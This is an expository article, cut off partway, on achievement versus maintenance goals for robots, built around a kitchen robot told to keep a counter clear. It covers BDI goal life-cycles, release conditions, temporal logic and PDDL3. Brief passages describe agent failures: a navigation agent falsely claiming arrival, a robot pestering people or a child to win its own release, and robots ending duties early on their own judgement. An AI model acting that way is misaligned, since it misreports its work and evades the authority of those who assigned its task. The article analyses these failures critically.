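# Achievement goals and maintenance goals: when an ongoing physical task counts as finished

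## Reaching a state and keeping it: the distinction and a worked example

The terms "achievement goal" and "maintenance goal" come from research on agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. An achievement goal, such as "clear the counter", is to bring about a state, and an agent drops it once it believes that the state has come about. A maintenance goal, such as "keep the counter clear", is to keep a condition true over time, and an agent retains it even while the condition holds. The distinction matters most where things keep changing, as in a family kitchen.

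Writers on agents draw a similar distinction. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) surveyed the goal types that agent programmers used, and classed an achievement goal as a goal about a single state and a maintenance goal as a goal about multiple states. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps working to hold its temperature range after the room first gets warm enough. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls the two kinds "transient" and "invariant" goals. A car can set aside the transient goal of charging its battery to 80% once it reaches 80%, but it never completes the invariant goal of not colliding. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, observe that much of the literature deals with achievement goals and only sometimes with maintenance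 goals.

A maintenance goal given to a robot in the physical world is a duty to keep a condition true, called the maintained condition and written m.

People rarely make clear whether they want a state reached or maintained. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that a request to get the living room ready for guests without moving the children's puzzle leaves the completion criterion unstated, along with most of the objects and all of the steps. The room might have to be ready when the first guest arrives or stay ready all evening. Test designers have to pick one reading. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, tidying the room is one of four open-ended household scenarios, each specifying the objects, where they start and where they belong. This gives tidying an end state, whereas a parent who says "keep your room tidy" wants the room to stay that way.

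### One counter, 08:00 to 22:00

Take a kitchen robot and a single day. The maintained condition m is "the counter is clear".

| Time | What happens | Is m true? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Someone tells the robot to keep the counter clear; three items lie on it | No |
| 08:06 | The last of the three items is off the counter | Yes |
| 12:00 | Two items appear | No |
| 12:10 | Both items are gone | Yes |
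| 18:00 | Someone starts cooking on the counter | No |
| 19:00 | The cooking ends | No |
| 19:05 | The counter is clear again | Yes |
| 22:00 | Someone tells the robot "that's all for today" | Yes |

A second robot works in an identical kitchen, with the same three items and the same instruction. It clears the counter by 08:06, reports "done" and stops. The report is true at that moment. A photograph of the counter at 08:06 would look the same in both kitchens, and a film of everything since 08:00 could too.

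"Clear the counter" and "keep the counter clear" have the same goal picture, an empty worktop, so looking at the worktop at 08:06 won't show which instruction the robot was given. The instructions differ in what the robot must do afterwards. Under "clear the counter" it has nothing more to do, and the second robot is right to stop. If it came back at 12:00 to remove two more items, it would be doing unrequested work and possibly taking somebody's lunch. Under "keep the counter clear" the robot must still respond to whatever is put there at noon, so the second robot has stopped too early.

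### Outside events, and what the robot believes

The arrival of the two items at 12:00 is an outside event (an "exogenous event" in the technical literature), a change in the world that the agent did not cause. Sifakis makes the same distinction between controllable actions, which the agent chooses, and uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs whatever the agent chooses. Outside events account for most of the difference between the two kinds of goal. If the kitchen were sealed and the robot never put anything on the counter itself, a clear counter would stay clear, and both instructions would require the same six minutes of work.

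Outside events can disrupt one-off jobs too. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must put a plant pot and a coffee cup in a cabinet and then close it. The cabinet closes again partway through, so the agent has to reopen it for the cup. The open door matters only until the job is finished, whereas a robot with an ongoing duty can face such reversals for as long as the duty exists.

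A robot also has no direct access to whether m is true. It acts on beliefs that it forms from its sensors. In *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (2013), Harland, Morley and colleagues describe agents built on the standard belief, desire and intention (BDI) design. Such an agent starts to restore a maintained condition when its beliefs imply that the condition is false, or to protect it when it predicts that the condition will fail. A robot therefore does not respond to an item it has not noticed. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow an agent to have either the goal that p becomes true or the goal that it comes to believe p.

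A robot's beliefs can go wrong in at least two ways. One is that it misjudges its own work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, note that a computer command returns a code for success or failure, whereas a gripper closing on a cup does not. Their system therefore runs an evaluator after every manipulation. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the evaluator judges correctly with probability α, a single attempt produces a false "done" with probability (1 − p)(1 − α) and a false "not done" with probability p(1 − α). With p = 0.85, the value Wang and colleagues use to plot their results, and an illustrative α of 0.9, 1.5% of attempts would end in a false "done" and 8.5% in a false "not done". For a one-off job the false "done" is the worse error, because the robot leaves without having moved the cup. A robot with an ongoing duty should check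 again later, so the same mistake only delays the work.

Correct beliefs also go out of date. In *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2025) built a planner for robots that hold several standing instructions at once, such as opening the window if the temperature is high, in a simulated home that changes on its own. The robot keeps a memory of timestamped facts, from which a language model estimates whether each instruction's condition currently holds. Without fresh evidence, the uncertainty of an estimate must grow from one step to the next, and the planner discards any estimate whose uncertainty has fallen. If a robot last looked at the counter at 08:06, it should be noticeably less sure by 11:59 of what is there.

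### Four things that "finished" runs together

When someone asks whether the robot has finished, the question may be about any of these:

- whether the condition holds now;
- whether the duty is over;
- whether the robot may stop acting;
- whether the robot may stop watching.

When an accurate robot does a one-off job, the answers to all four questions become "yes" at the same moment, so one word is usually enough, but with a duty the answers don't all become "yes" together.

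| Moment | Condition holds | Duty over | May stop acting | May stop watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:06, counter just cleared | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 12:05, two items on it | No | No | No | No |
| 18:30, someone cooking | No | No | Yes | Depends on the instruction |
| 22:00, "that's all for today" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 08:06 the first robot has nothing to do but is still on duty. Harland and colleagues describe achievement goals as goals of accomplishment and maintenance goals as goals of monitoring, because a maintenance goal causes no activity by itself but gives rise to other goals when triggered. A robot adopts a recovery goal to restore a violated condition and a preventive goal when it predicts a violation. Both are achievement goals. Between 08:06 and 12:00 the robot needs neither, as long as it can find out about the items at noon.

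The row for the cooking hour can be read in more than one way. On one reading, the robot is in suspension: its duty still exists, but it neither watches nor restores the condition. Something then has to bring it back at 19:00, such as a word from the cook or a clock. On another reading, the person meant "clear whenever nobody is using it" all along, so the cooking violates nothing. The robot stands back at 18:30 on both readings, but on the second it has to keep watching so that it can see the cook leave.

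A duty can also end while the condition is false. If the cook had said "that's all for today" at 18:30, the duty would have ended with pans all over the counter. A duty ends through either a release condition, meaning that its purpose has lapsed, or a failure condition, F, meaning that the robot can no longer keep it. Agent researchers call the release condition the success condition, S. This name can be confusing because, in the notation of Harland and colleagues, the S of an achievement goal is the state that the agent must reach. In a maintenance goal, the protected condition is written separately and S only ends the goal. The second robot behaved at 08:06 as though m were S.

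Current robot software often ties several of the four senses to one signal. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on navigation in simulated buildings, with a STOP action that both declares the goal reached and permanently ends the episode. An agent that used up its allowed movements without issuing STOP scored zero, even if it was standing at the goal. Agents could also declare success falsely. In one run, where success meant stopping within three metres of the endpoint, the agent stopped 3.99 metres away and claimed to have arrived. In the system of Wang and colleagues, a task similarly ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so a model with nothing to do for the moment must call one, if only to wait, to keep the task open.

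That design is sensible for errands, but Zhou and colleagues themselves point out its limit for household work. They note that each trial starts from a prepared state and ends in a reset, while a robot in a home stays in the same place as objects move, doors close and its battery drains. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated home with smoke alarms, leaks and falls, instead scores the recorded state of the house throughout the episode and at its end, so a pan that catches fire after the agent has stopped still counts as a failure.

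### Sentences about time

Checking whether a counter is clear requires looking at only one moment, but checking whether a robot has kept it clear requires the trace, the sequence of states the world passes through while the robot acts. Linear temporal logic, a formal language that computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, can express conditions on a trace. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), an expression in the logic is true or false of a whole trace, and a goal condition with no temporal operator concerns only the current step. Four patterns of expression are enough to describe household duties.

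| Pattern | True of a trace when | Household sentence |
|---|---|---|
| eventually p (◇p) | p is true at some moment, now or later | "The dishes will get washed at some point." |
| always p (□p) | p is true at every moment from now on | "The pan never catches fire." |
| p until r (p U r) | r comes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before it | "The oven stays on until the timer rings." |
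| whenever q, then p within t | after every moment at which q is true, p is true at a moment no more than t later | "If the floor gets wet, it is dry within five minutes." |

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write an achievement goal for m as "eventually m" and a maintenance goal as "always m". In both kitchens, "eventually m" is satisfied at 08:06. "Always m" is false from 08:00, because three items are already on the counter. Even if the clock starts at 08:06, it becomes false at noon, when somebody puts two things down, though the robot has done nothing wrong. "Always" suits Sifakis's collisions and burning pans, where the system starts in a good state and one violation is a disaster, but it is unworkable for a surface that people use. "The counter is clear until someone says that's all for today" gives the duty an end, but it also fails at noon.

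Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also give a formula for a reactive maintenance goal, where the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. The formula is □(¬m → ◇m), or "whenever m is false, m is eventually true again". The first robot's day satisfies it, but so would a day on which the two items sat on the counter from 12:00 until 21:59, which hardly anyone would call keeping the counter clear.

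The fourth pattern therefore includes a time limit t. Measured from the start of each violation, the first robot's delays are 6 minutes in the morning, 10 at noon and 65 in the evening. "Whenever the counter is not clear, it is clear within ten minutes" is true of the day up to 18:10 and false after that. If cooking does not count as a violation, the evening delay is only the 5 minutes after 19:00, and the robot meets the ten-minute limit all day. With a five-minute limit, it fails by 08:06. In the second kitchen, the ten-minute sentence becomes false soon after 12:10 unless somebody else tidies up.

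The counter itself does not determine the right value of t. Other duties have a built-in deadline. The checks that ElMallah and colleagues use contain no limit in minutes, but a pan left heating on the stove ignites 170 seconds after the alarm, so that is the deadline. For less strict duties, one can measure the delay instead of setting a fixed limit, as Yoo and colleagues do by averaging the number of steps a robot takes to complete a task after its condition is met.

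These sentences describe how a day went but leave open when a robot with a duty has finished, and three accounts answer that differently. In agent theory, where the two kinds of goal come from, a duty ends when the robot is released from it, so the first robot finishes at 22:00. In automated planning, the study of how to compute sequences of actions that reach a goal, a duty can be divided into finite jobs, and the robot then finishes jobs at 08:06, 12:10 and 19:05. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents on numerical rewards, a duty is judged by performance over time, so the day earns a score and no moment in it has to count as the finish.

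## The view that a duty ends only when it is released

An agent needs a rule for when to give up a goal, so that it neither quits at the first difficulty nor wastes time on something it cannot achieve. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed the best-known rule in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They say an agent has a persistent goal for p when it believes that p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. They also let a persistent goal depend on a reason, so that the agent may give it up once it believes the reason no longer holds. A robot fetching a blanket for a cold guest may therefore stop once it believes that it has brought the blanket, that there is no blanket in the house, or that the guest has gone home.

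"Clear the counter" fits this rule well. The robot believes at 08:00 that the counter is not clear, puts the last item away at 08:06 and drops the goal. If it applies the rule to "keep the counter clear" with the same p, that the counter is clear, it also stops at 08:06, which is the second robot's mistake. Between 08:06 and noon it cannot hold the persistent goal, because the definition requires it to believe p is false.

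Making p cover a longer period does not solve the problem. Suppose p is "the counter stays clear until 22:00". Clearing the counter at 08:06 no longer achieves p, so the robot carries on. But once somebody puts two items down at noon, p can never come true, and the robot may give up because its goal is impossible, just when somebody needs it.

On the release view, a robot with a duty may not stop just because the maintained condition is true. It may still stop if the reason for the duty has lapsed (the release condition, S) or if the duty has become impossible (the failure condition, F).

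### How maintenance goals entered agent programs

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, note that researchers first built the BDI architecture around accomplishment goals and recognised the importance of maintenance goals later. They credit this recognition to groups led by Braubach, Duff and Dastani, which published between 2004 and 2006. Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues (2005), in *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems*, observed that the BDI platforms of the time did not represent goals explicitly, and that most followed languages that treated goals as events. An event triggers a plan, and once the plan has run, the program keeps no record that the agent still has the goal. This is adequate for one-off tasks, but a duty has to continue after each plan that serves it has finished.

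Braubach and colleagues use the example of a group of robots that clean a building, such as a museum, by day and guard it by night. Each piece of dirt a robot sees gives it a new clean-up goal, which it drops when it has removed the dirt or when it arrives and finds that the wind has blown it away. But the robot has its goals of looking for dirt and patrolling from the start, and it keeps them for as long as it exists, however many clean-ups it finishes. A context condition, here whether it is day or night, determines which of these two goals it pursues.

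Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish achievement goals from maintenance goals by the rules for when an agent activates, suspends or drops them. An agent drops an achievement goal when it believes the goal has succeeded or failed. Their basic maintenance goal has only two rules. The agent activates it when the condition is false, and suspends it when the condition is true and the current plan has finished. Because no rule drops the goal, it lasts as long as the agent does. To let it end, they add a release condition, ψ, that triggers a drop. An agent in their system can't drop a suspended goal, so another rule reactivates the goal when ψ comes true, just to allow the drop.

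### The maintain construct, state by state

Harland and colleagues write an achievement goal as achieve(k, S, F) and a maintenance goal as maintain(k, m, S, F). Their parts compare as follows.

| Part | In achieve(k, S, F) | In maintain(k, m, S, F) |
|---|---|---|
| k, the context | What the agent must believe for the goal to apply | The same |
| m | Absent | The condition that the agent keeps true |
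| S | The state that the agent works to bring about | A sign that the goal's purpose has lapsed |
| F | Ends the goal as a failure | Ends the goal as a failure |

They define the second construct in one sentence: once k becomes true, the agent maintains m until it believes S or F.

An achievement goal, once active, generates plans until the agent believes S or F. A maintenance goal starts in a state called Inactive. When the agent believes k, the goal moves to Monitoring, a state that achievement goals lack, in which the agent only checks m. If the agent comes to believe that m is false, the goal moves to Active and the agent adopts a recovery goal. The agent can also adopt a preventive goal if it predicts that m will become false. When m is true again, the goal returns to Monitoring. If the agent moves the goal to Suspended, it stops monitoring m and aborts any recovery goal in progress.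 If the agent believes S, the goal moves to Satisfied and stays there. If the agent believes F, the goal has failed.

In this notation the recovery goal is achieve(¬m, m, F_R), where the context is that m is false, the success condition is m, and F_R is the recovery goal's own failure condition. For "keep the counter clear", the recovery goal is "clear the counter". The release view keeps the ordinary sense of "finished", because the robot finishes a recovery goal every time it clears the counter, even though the duty that produced the goal remains.

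For the first robot's day, let k be "the family is at home", which is true throughout. Let S be "the person who gave the duty has said that's all for today" and F be "the robot's arm no longer works". Suppose the robot suspends the duty while someone is cooking.

| Time | What the robot comes to believe | State of the duty | Recovery goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Three items are on the counter | Inactive, Monitoring, then Active | Adopts the first |
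| 08:06 | The counter is clear | Monitoring | Completes the first |
| 12:00 | Two items are on the counter | Active | Adopts the second |
| 12:10 | The counter is clear | Monitoring | Completes the second |
| 18:00 | Someone is cooking | Suspended | None |
| 19:00 | The cooking has ended and pans are on the counter | Active | Adopts the third |
| 19:05 | The counter is clear | Monitoring | Completes the third |
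| 22:00 | The person has said "that's all for today" | Satisfied | None |

The designer can also account for the cooking hour in m or k. Putting "clear whenever nobody is using it" in m keeps the robot in Monitoring. Or the designer could put "nobody is cooking" in k, so that the duty goes back to Inactive at 18:00 and the robot only has to notice when the cook stops.

The failure condition needs as much care as the release condition. Harland and colleagues have the agent retry a recovery goal that fails, but it can give up if F includes either its belief that it cannot restore m or the failure of a single recovery goal. If one failure is enough, a plate that slips from the gripper at 12:01 could end the duty for the day, with lunch still on the counter. A robot that cannot give up could spend the afternoon pulling at a jar that is glued down. Harland and colleagues assume that recovery typically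 succeeds and leave other responses aside. A robot in a real kitchen would need some, such as asking for help after a set number of failed attempts.

### Complete many times, complete once

Harland and colleagues separate the duty from its recovery goals, so they can give "complete" two meanings for a maintenance goal. The goal is recovery complete when the agent has restored m after a violation. It is permanently complete when S is true, because its purpose has then lapsed and the agent need do nothing more about it. On the counter day, the duty becomes recovery complete at 08:06, 12:10 and 19:05, and permanently complete only at 22:00. Harland and colleagues don't count a duty that ends through F as complete in either sense.

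Both meanings allow for degrees. If the robot counts each item it removes as one effect, then at 12:05, with one of the two items gone, the noon recovery is 50% complete. The agent can measure permanent completeness by the share of the release condition S that is already true, provided S has parts. The counter's S is a single remark, so the estimate is 0% until 22:00 and 100% afterwards, and the robot can't use it to judge how long it has left.

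Their main example has an S with parts. A Mars rover leaves its base each day to study rocks, and it has a duty to protect its battery:

maintain(not at base, battery above 30%, no priority science targets left, battery not working)

A 30% charge is enough to get the rover back to base. The duty applies whenever the rover is away from base, and lapses when the rover has no priority targets left to visit. In the worked run, the rover has just positioned its arm over the first rock when its charge falls below the 30% limit. The duty becomes 0% recovery complete, and the rover adopts the recovery goal of pausing to recharge, which suspends its exploration. Once the rover has recharged, the duty is 100% recovery complete and exploration resumes.

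The estimate of permanent completeness is less straightforward because it can fall. The rover starts with two known places to study, a rock and a canyon, so after it studies the rock, the duty is estimated to be 50% permanently complete. It then surveys the canyon and finds four targets there. One target out of five is now done, so the estimate drops to 20%. The work on the rock still counts, but the duty will last longer than first estimated.

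Neither figure measures how well an agent has kept its duty. If the lunch things sat on the counter until 21:59, the duty would still be 100% recovery complete once the robot cleared them, and permanently complete a minute later. Harland and colleagues suggest that a rover might compare its recharging time on one day with that on earlier days. This comparison would give some indication of quality, but it does not affect when the duty ends.

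### Keeping the condition without seeking release

Harland and colleagues stress that an agent with a maintenance goal is not trying to bring about S. The rover does bring about S by visiting the targets one by one, but it visits them to pursue a separate achievement goal, which is to explore the region. Its battery duty gives it no reason to visit them. Harland and colleagues don't estimate progress towards S by counting resources, because the agent is not spending any to reach S.

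A planner that tried to make S true would behave badly. The easiest way to make "no priority targets left" true is to strike the remaining targets off the list, or to skip the survey that would find more. A kitchen robot that sought "someone has said that's all for today" could ask for its release every five minutes until someone gave in, or ask the youngest child. Each of these would satisfy S as written. Programmers can easily make this mistake because the two kinds of goal share a notation. Code that plans to make S true for an achievement goal will do the same for a maintenance goal unless somebody prevents it.

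Harland and colleagues suggest that one use for an estimate of permanent completeness is to identify duties with only a short time left to run, which it may be appropriate for the agent to drop. This does not fit well with the principle that a duty ends only when it is released. If somebody leaves a cup on the kitchen counter at 21:50 and the robot decides that ten minutes of duty are hardly worth the trip, it has moved its own release from 22:00 to 21:50. That is harmless with a cup, but a rover that stopped protecting its battery because it estimated that it was nearly done could find four more targets and lack the charge to get home. The estimate is easier to defend as a guide to planning. In the rover example, a rover that calculates it is halfway through and has already had to recharge once may choose to drive more slowly.

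### Reasoning in advance about what a robot can keep

A designer may want to know before installing the robot whether it can keep its duty at all. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, developed a logic called BDI-ATLES for such questions. Its central formula states that a group of agents can force some outcome, whatever everyone else does, assuming that certain agents have particular plans and goals. Their example is a small game in which two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. One player can force a win if it has plans for navigating, collecting and depositing, but if it lacks the collecting plans, its opponent may win.

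In the kitchen, the robot is one player and the family are the others. "The robot can force the counter to be always clear" is false, because anyone can put down a cup. It may be true that at every moment, if the counter is not clear, the robot has some way to get it clear. The designer has to write this weaker statement in that form because the logic's grammar requires a separate claim about what the agents can force for every temporal operator. If the weaker statement is true, the robot never loses the ability to clear the counter, but it may not use that ability.

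Yadav and Sardina also define which behaviour counts as rational for a BDI agent. At every step of a trace, the agent must be carrying out one of its plans for a goal that is still active, and a marking function records which goals it has achieved. This works for carrying gold to a depot. But if the marking removed "the counter is clear" for good at 08:06, the robot would have no active goal to justify clearing away the lunch things, and the noon clean-up would count as irrational. For duties, the marking has to restore the goal each time m becomes false and remove it permanently only on release.

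### Who may release the robot

In the maintain construct, the duty ends when the agent believes that condition S holds. In a sense, then, the robot always releases itself, and the designer, by choosing S, decides what it must believe first. Even that limit is weak, since Braubach and colleagues let an agent drop an adopted goal whenever it decides to stop pursuing it. A goal is the robot's own attitude, so having one does not bind the robot to anyone else.

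In Munindar Singh's account of commitments between agents, a commitment is something that one agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. The creditor can release the debtor. A debtor that gives up of its own accord cancels the commitment instead, and other rules can hold it to account for doing so. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (2021), by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, extends the theory to promises to keep something true. If the kitchen robot's duty is a commitment of this kind, the person who assigned it is the creditor. The robot can fail or refuse, but it cannot release itself. A guest who says "oh, leave that" cannot end the duty either, although a sensible robot would leave the plate alone for a while.

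There are three obvious candidates for ending the duty, and each goes wrong in its own way.

| Who or what ends the duty | Release condition | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own judgement | "Nobody will need the counter again today" | The house is quiet at 21:00, the robot stands down, and someone makes a late snack |
| The person who gave the duty | "She has said that's all for today" | She goes to bed without saying it |
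| A preset expiry | "It is 22:00" | The guests stay until midnight |

The robot's own judgement is the weakest of the three, because the robot has to guess other people's plans and benefits from guessing early if it has other work to do. Asking the person respects her authority as creditor but relies on her memory. Only a preset expiry is sure to end the duty, so it makes a good backstop. For example, S can be "she has said so, or it is 22:00". That is reasonable for a counter but would be reckless for a duty to watch a lit stove, because the clock could end the watch while the gas was still burning. For the stove, a designer would do better to join the conditions with "and", so that the watch ends only when the burner is off and the person has said that the robot may go.

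### A release condition that is missing, or wrongly believed

People often give duties without saying when they end. In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues note that an agent may never drop a maintenance goal. Harland and colleagues also allow for a maintenance goal that lasts for the agent's entire existence, which for a rover might mean several months. This suits keeping a rover's battery charged, since the rover needs power for as long as it operates, but it suits household requests much less well. Somebody who says "keep the counter clear" before a dinner party probably doesn't mean it to apply months later. If a robot treats every such request as permanent, it will have more and more duties to monitor, and eventually two of them will conflict, perhaps "keep the counter clear" and "keep the fruit bowl where I can reach it".

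The release view requires every duty to have an S but gives no rule for choosing one when nobody has specified it. The natural remedy is for the robot to ask for one when it accepts the duty, or to propose an end and let the person correct it.

A robot can also believe S when S is false. For example, someone on the phone in the kitchen says "that's all for today" to a colleague, and the robot thinks the person is talking to it. A mistake about m only delays the work, but after a mistake about S the duty moves to Satisfied and stays there, so the robot does not check again.

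Small error rates therefore add up. Suppose the robot judges once a minute whether it has been released, and each judgement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false "yes", independently of the others. From 08:00 to 22:00 it makes 840 judgements, and the chance that it wrongly ends its duty during that time is 1 − 0.999^840, or about 57%. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 the chance is still about 8%. Real errors would tend to cluster around moments like the phone call, so these figures are only a guide. Missing a real release does little harm, since the person sees the robot still at work and repeats herself. So the robot should require stronger evidence for S than for m, and asking "do you mean me?" is a minor nuisance compared with an unattended afternoon.

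### Suspension, and instructions that arrive midway

Definitions of suspension vary more than definitions of release. A designer who takes the term from one system and the behaviour from another could accidentally leave a duty unmonitored.

| Source | When a maintenance goal is suspended | What happens if m becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| van Riemsdijk and colleagues | Whenever m is true and no plan is running | The agent reactivates the goal and fixes m |
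| Braubach and colleagues | When the goal's context no longer applies | The agent cannot pursue the goal until the context returns |
| Harland and colleagues | When the agent chooses to suspend it | The agent doesn't notice, because it no longer monitors m |

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call a duty suspended when it is in the state that Harland and colleagues call Monitoring. In the counter day, "suspended" has the last meaning in the table. If the cook leaves at 18:20 to take a call and doesn't come back, the robot won't learn about the abandoned pans until 19:00 or until somebody or something wakes it.

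Suspending an errand is less risky than suspending a duty. A one-off job usually stays about where the agent left it, but the condition that a duty protects can fail at any time, and an agent that has suspended the duty will not notice. Thangarajah and colleagues describe three robots searching for the survivors of an air crash. One of them, Alpha, interrupts its search to help carry a survivor and searches the rest of its area afterwards. Alpha also has a duty to keep itself charged, and if it suspended that duty during a rescue, it could run out of power while carrying a survivor.

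A robot that has suspended a task also has to keep listening for its release. Otherwise it will miss a "that's all for today" at 18:30, come back at 19:00 and start clearing pans after it has been released.

Interruptions in a home usually come from another request. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for robots that receive a new instruction while carrying out an old one. The planner can combine the new task with the current one, interrupt the current task, queue the new task for later, or ask for clarification. Each step of a task has a label for whether the robot may break it off at once, only at the next safe point, or not at all. On 120 written household scenes, the planner chose the right response 74.2% of the time, against 59.2% for a language model that picked a response directly. It scored 100% when given a correct translation of each instruction into robot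 steps, but the marking scheme follows the same rules as the planner, so this score is less impressive than it looks. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot working at two tables, the planner interrupted the current step at the correct moment every time, while the best of the rival planners, which ignore the labels, averaged 51.6%.

When the release condition is met in the version by van Riemsdijk and colleagues, the agent drops the goal and whatever remains of its plan. A robot may still need to reach a safe point before it stops. If the person says "that's all for today" while the robot is holding a full saucepan, the robot should end the duty but still put the saucepan down.

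Some of the rival planners rewrote the whole schedule whenever an instruction arrived, and Zhang and colleagues found that these planners often dropped or reordered pending steps, in one case in 84 of the 120 scenes. Dropping a step from an errand leaves the errand incomplete, but dropping a standing duty would release the robot from it without anyone having decided to. CIRRA avoids this by never removing a step from the existing schedule. When it pre-empts a task, it puts the unfinished part back afterwards, so a new instruction can suspend an old task but cannot cancel it.

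The same safeguard leaves no way to tell the robot to stop. All four responses either add work or ask a question, and none corresponds to "that's all for today". The planner also has no natural way to take on a duty. Before accepting an instruction, it checks whether the action and the location are clear, and "keep the counter clear" could pass both checks without anyone having said for how long. Each step in its schedule is pending, active or done, but has no duration, and none of the 120 instructions is to keep something in a particular state. A duty marked "done" at 08:06 would disappear from the schedule, and one marked "active" all day would block every step queued behind it. The planner could handle the counter only as a series of separate clean-ups, each with its own end.

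## The view that a duty can be cut into finite jobs

A planner is a program that works out a robot's actions in advance. It takes a description of the present state, the available actions and a goal, and returns a finite list of actions. It cannot use "keep the counter clear" as a goal until somebody restates the duty, either as a condition on a finite period or as a series of jobs, like the separate clean-ups that CIRRA would have to queue. On this view, the second robot did nothing wrong by stopping at 08:06, since every plan ends. On the same view, somebody should have arranged for another plan to start at noon.

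### From the last state to the whole trace

In classical planning, the basic form of automated planning, a goal is a condition on a single state, the state after the last action. A plan is valid if the robot can carry out each action in turn and the goal is true at the end, whatever happens in between. A plan that sweeps all three items onto the floor is valid for "the counter is clear", and so is one that piles ten more things on the counter before removing everything.

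*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) lists the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, its actions have predictable effects, and it is the only cause of change. The last assumption holds in a sealed kitchen, where a final-state goal is enough even for a duty because nobody else can undo the agent's work. It no longer holds once somebody else can come in and put their lunch down.

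A final-state goal also cannot express an instruction about what happens along the way, such as never stacking anything on a fragile block. Researchers therefore began to write goals as conditions on the whole sequence of states, called temporally extended goals. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added a set of these to PDDL, the language used for problems in the International Planning Competition. Before PDDL3, a plan was valid if the goal was true in its final state. Under PDDL3, the goal must be true of the whole sequence, with a time attached to each state.

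The operators below matter most for household duties. In the last column, m stands for "the counter is clear" and the clock starts at 08:00.

| Operator | True of a trace when | The first robot's day |
|---|---|---|
| at end m | m is true in the last state | True at 22:00 |
| always m | m is true in every state | False from 08:00 |
| sometime m | m is true in at least one state | True from 08:06 |
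| at-most-once m | m is true during at most one unbroken stretch | False from 12:10, when a second clear stretch begins |
| within 10 m | m is true in some state no later than minute 10 | True from 08:06 |
| always-within 10 (not m) m | every state in which m is false has a state with m true no more than 10 minutes later | False from 18:10 |

"Within 10" sets one deadline, counted from the start of the plan. The second robot meets it at 08:06, and nothing that happens to the counter afterwards changes that. "Always-within" sets a new deadline each time the counter stops being clear, so it is closer to a duty.

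PDDL3 treats a goal written without an operator as "at end". Gerevini and Long chose this default so that existing problem files would keep their meaning, and they point out that it departs from ordinary temporal logic, where an unmarked condition applies to the current state. The default is sensible for a competition but awkward for duties. Someone who wants the counter kept clear but writes only "counter clear" has asked for a one-off job, and the planner will return a valid plan without any sign that the operator is missing.

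### The ten-minute rule

"Always-within" turns the ten-minute limit into a rule that a planner can check. The definition allows a delay of exactly ten minutes, so the first robot's noon clean-up barely passes. The robot fails only at 18:10, when somebody is still cooking.

Exempting the cooking takes more care than it seems to. The obvious change is to start the clock only when the counter is not clear and nobody is cooking. That takes care of the pans. But suppose somebody leaves a cup on the counter at 17:58. Nobody is cooking yet, so the clock starts, and the counter must be clear by 18:08. The robot either reaches around the cook for the cup or fails. The exemption has to go into the second half of the rule as well:

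whenever the counter is not clear and nobody is cooking, then within ten minutes it is clear or somebody is cooking

The cup now causes no failure, because the cooking at 18:00 stops its clock. This version also has a loophole, since someone could keep the counter cluttered all day without a violation by boiling an egg every nine minutes, but a family is unlikely to do that.

The rule can also fail because the trace ends too early. If the person says "that's all for today" at 12:05, when the robot has removed one of the two lunch items, the trace ends before the counter becomes clear again. The rule is then false, even though the robot had five minutes left. The designer can excuse any clutter that appears in the last ten minutes, but then nobody has to remove a cup that arrives at 21:55.

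Gerevini and Long also include an operator, hold-during, that resembles a duty with a preset expiry. It requires a condition to hold from one stated time up to another. "Hold during 08:00 to 22:00, counter clear" is as strict as "always" inside its window, so the counter day fails it at 08:00 too. The related operator hold-after is meant for a condition that must be true after a stated time. Gerevini and Long suggest writing it with "sometime-after", which requires only that, for each state after that time, the condition is true then or later. A trace passes if the condition is true in its last state. The counter day would therefore pass "hold after 08:06, counter clear", despite lunch and cooking, because the counter was clear at 22:00.

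All these tests apply to a day that has already happened. A planner has to schedule the day in advance, so it needs to know what other people will do. PDDL can represent outside events with timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at times listed in the problem. If the family always puts lunch down at 12:00, the problem can include that time and the planner can schedule the clean-up. If lunch arrives unannounced, the planner can only replan once the robot has noticed it. The ten-minute rule therefore works better as a check on the record than as an instruction to the planner.

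### Hard rules and preferences

A valid plan must satisfy every constraint, so one slow clean-up makes the whole day's plan invalid. In PDDL3, a user can instead mark a constraint as a weighted preference, and the planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations.

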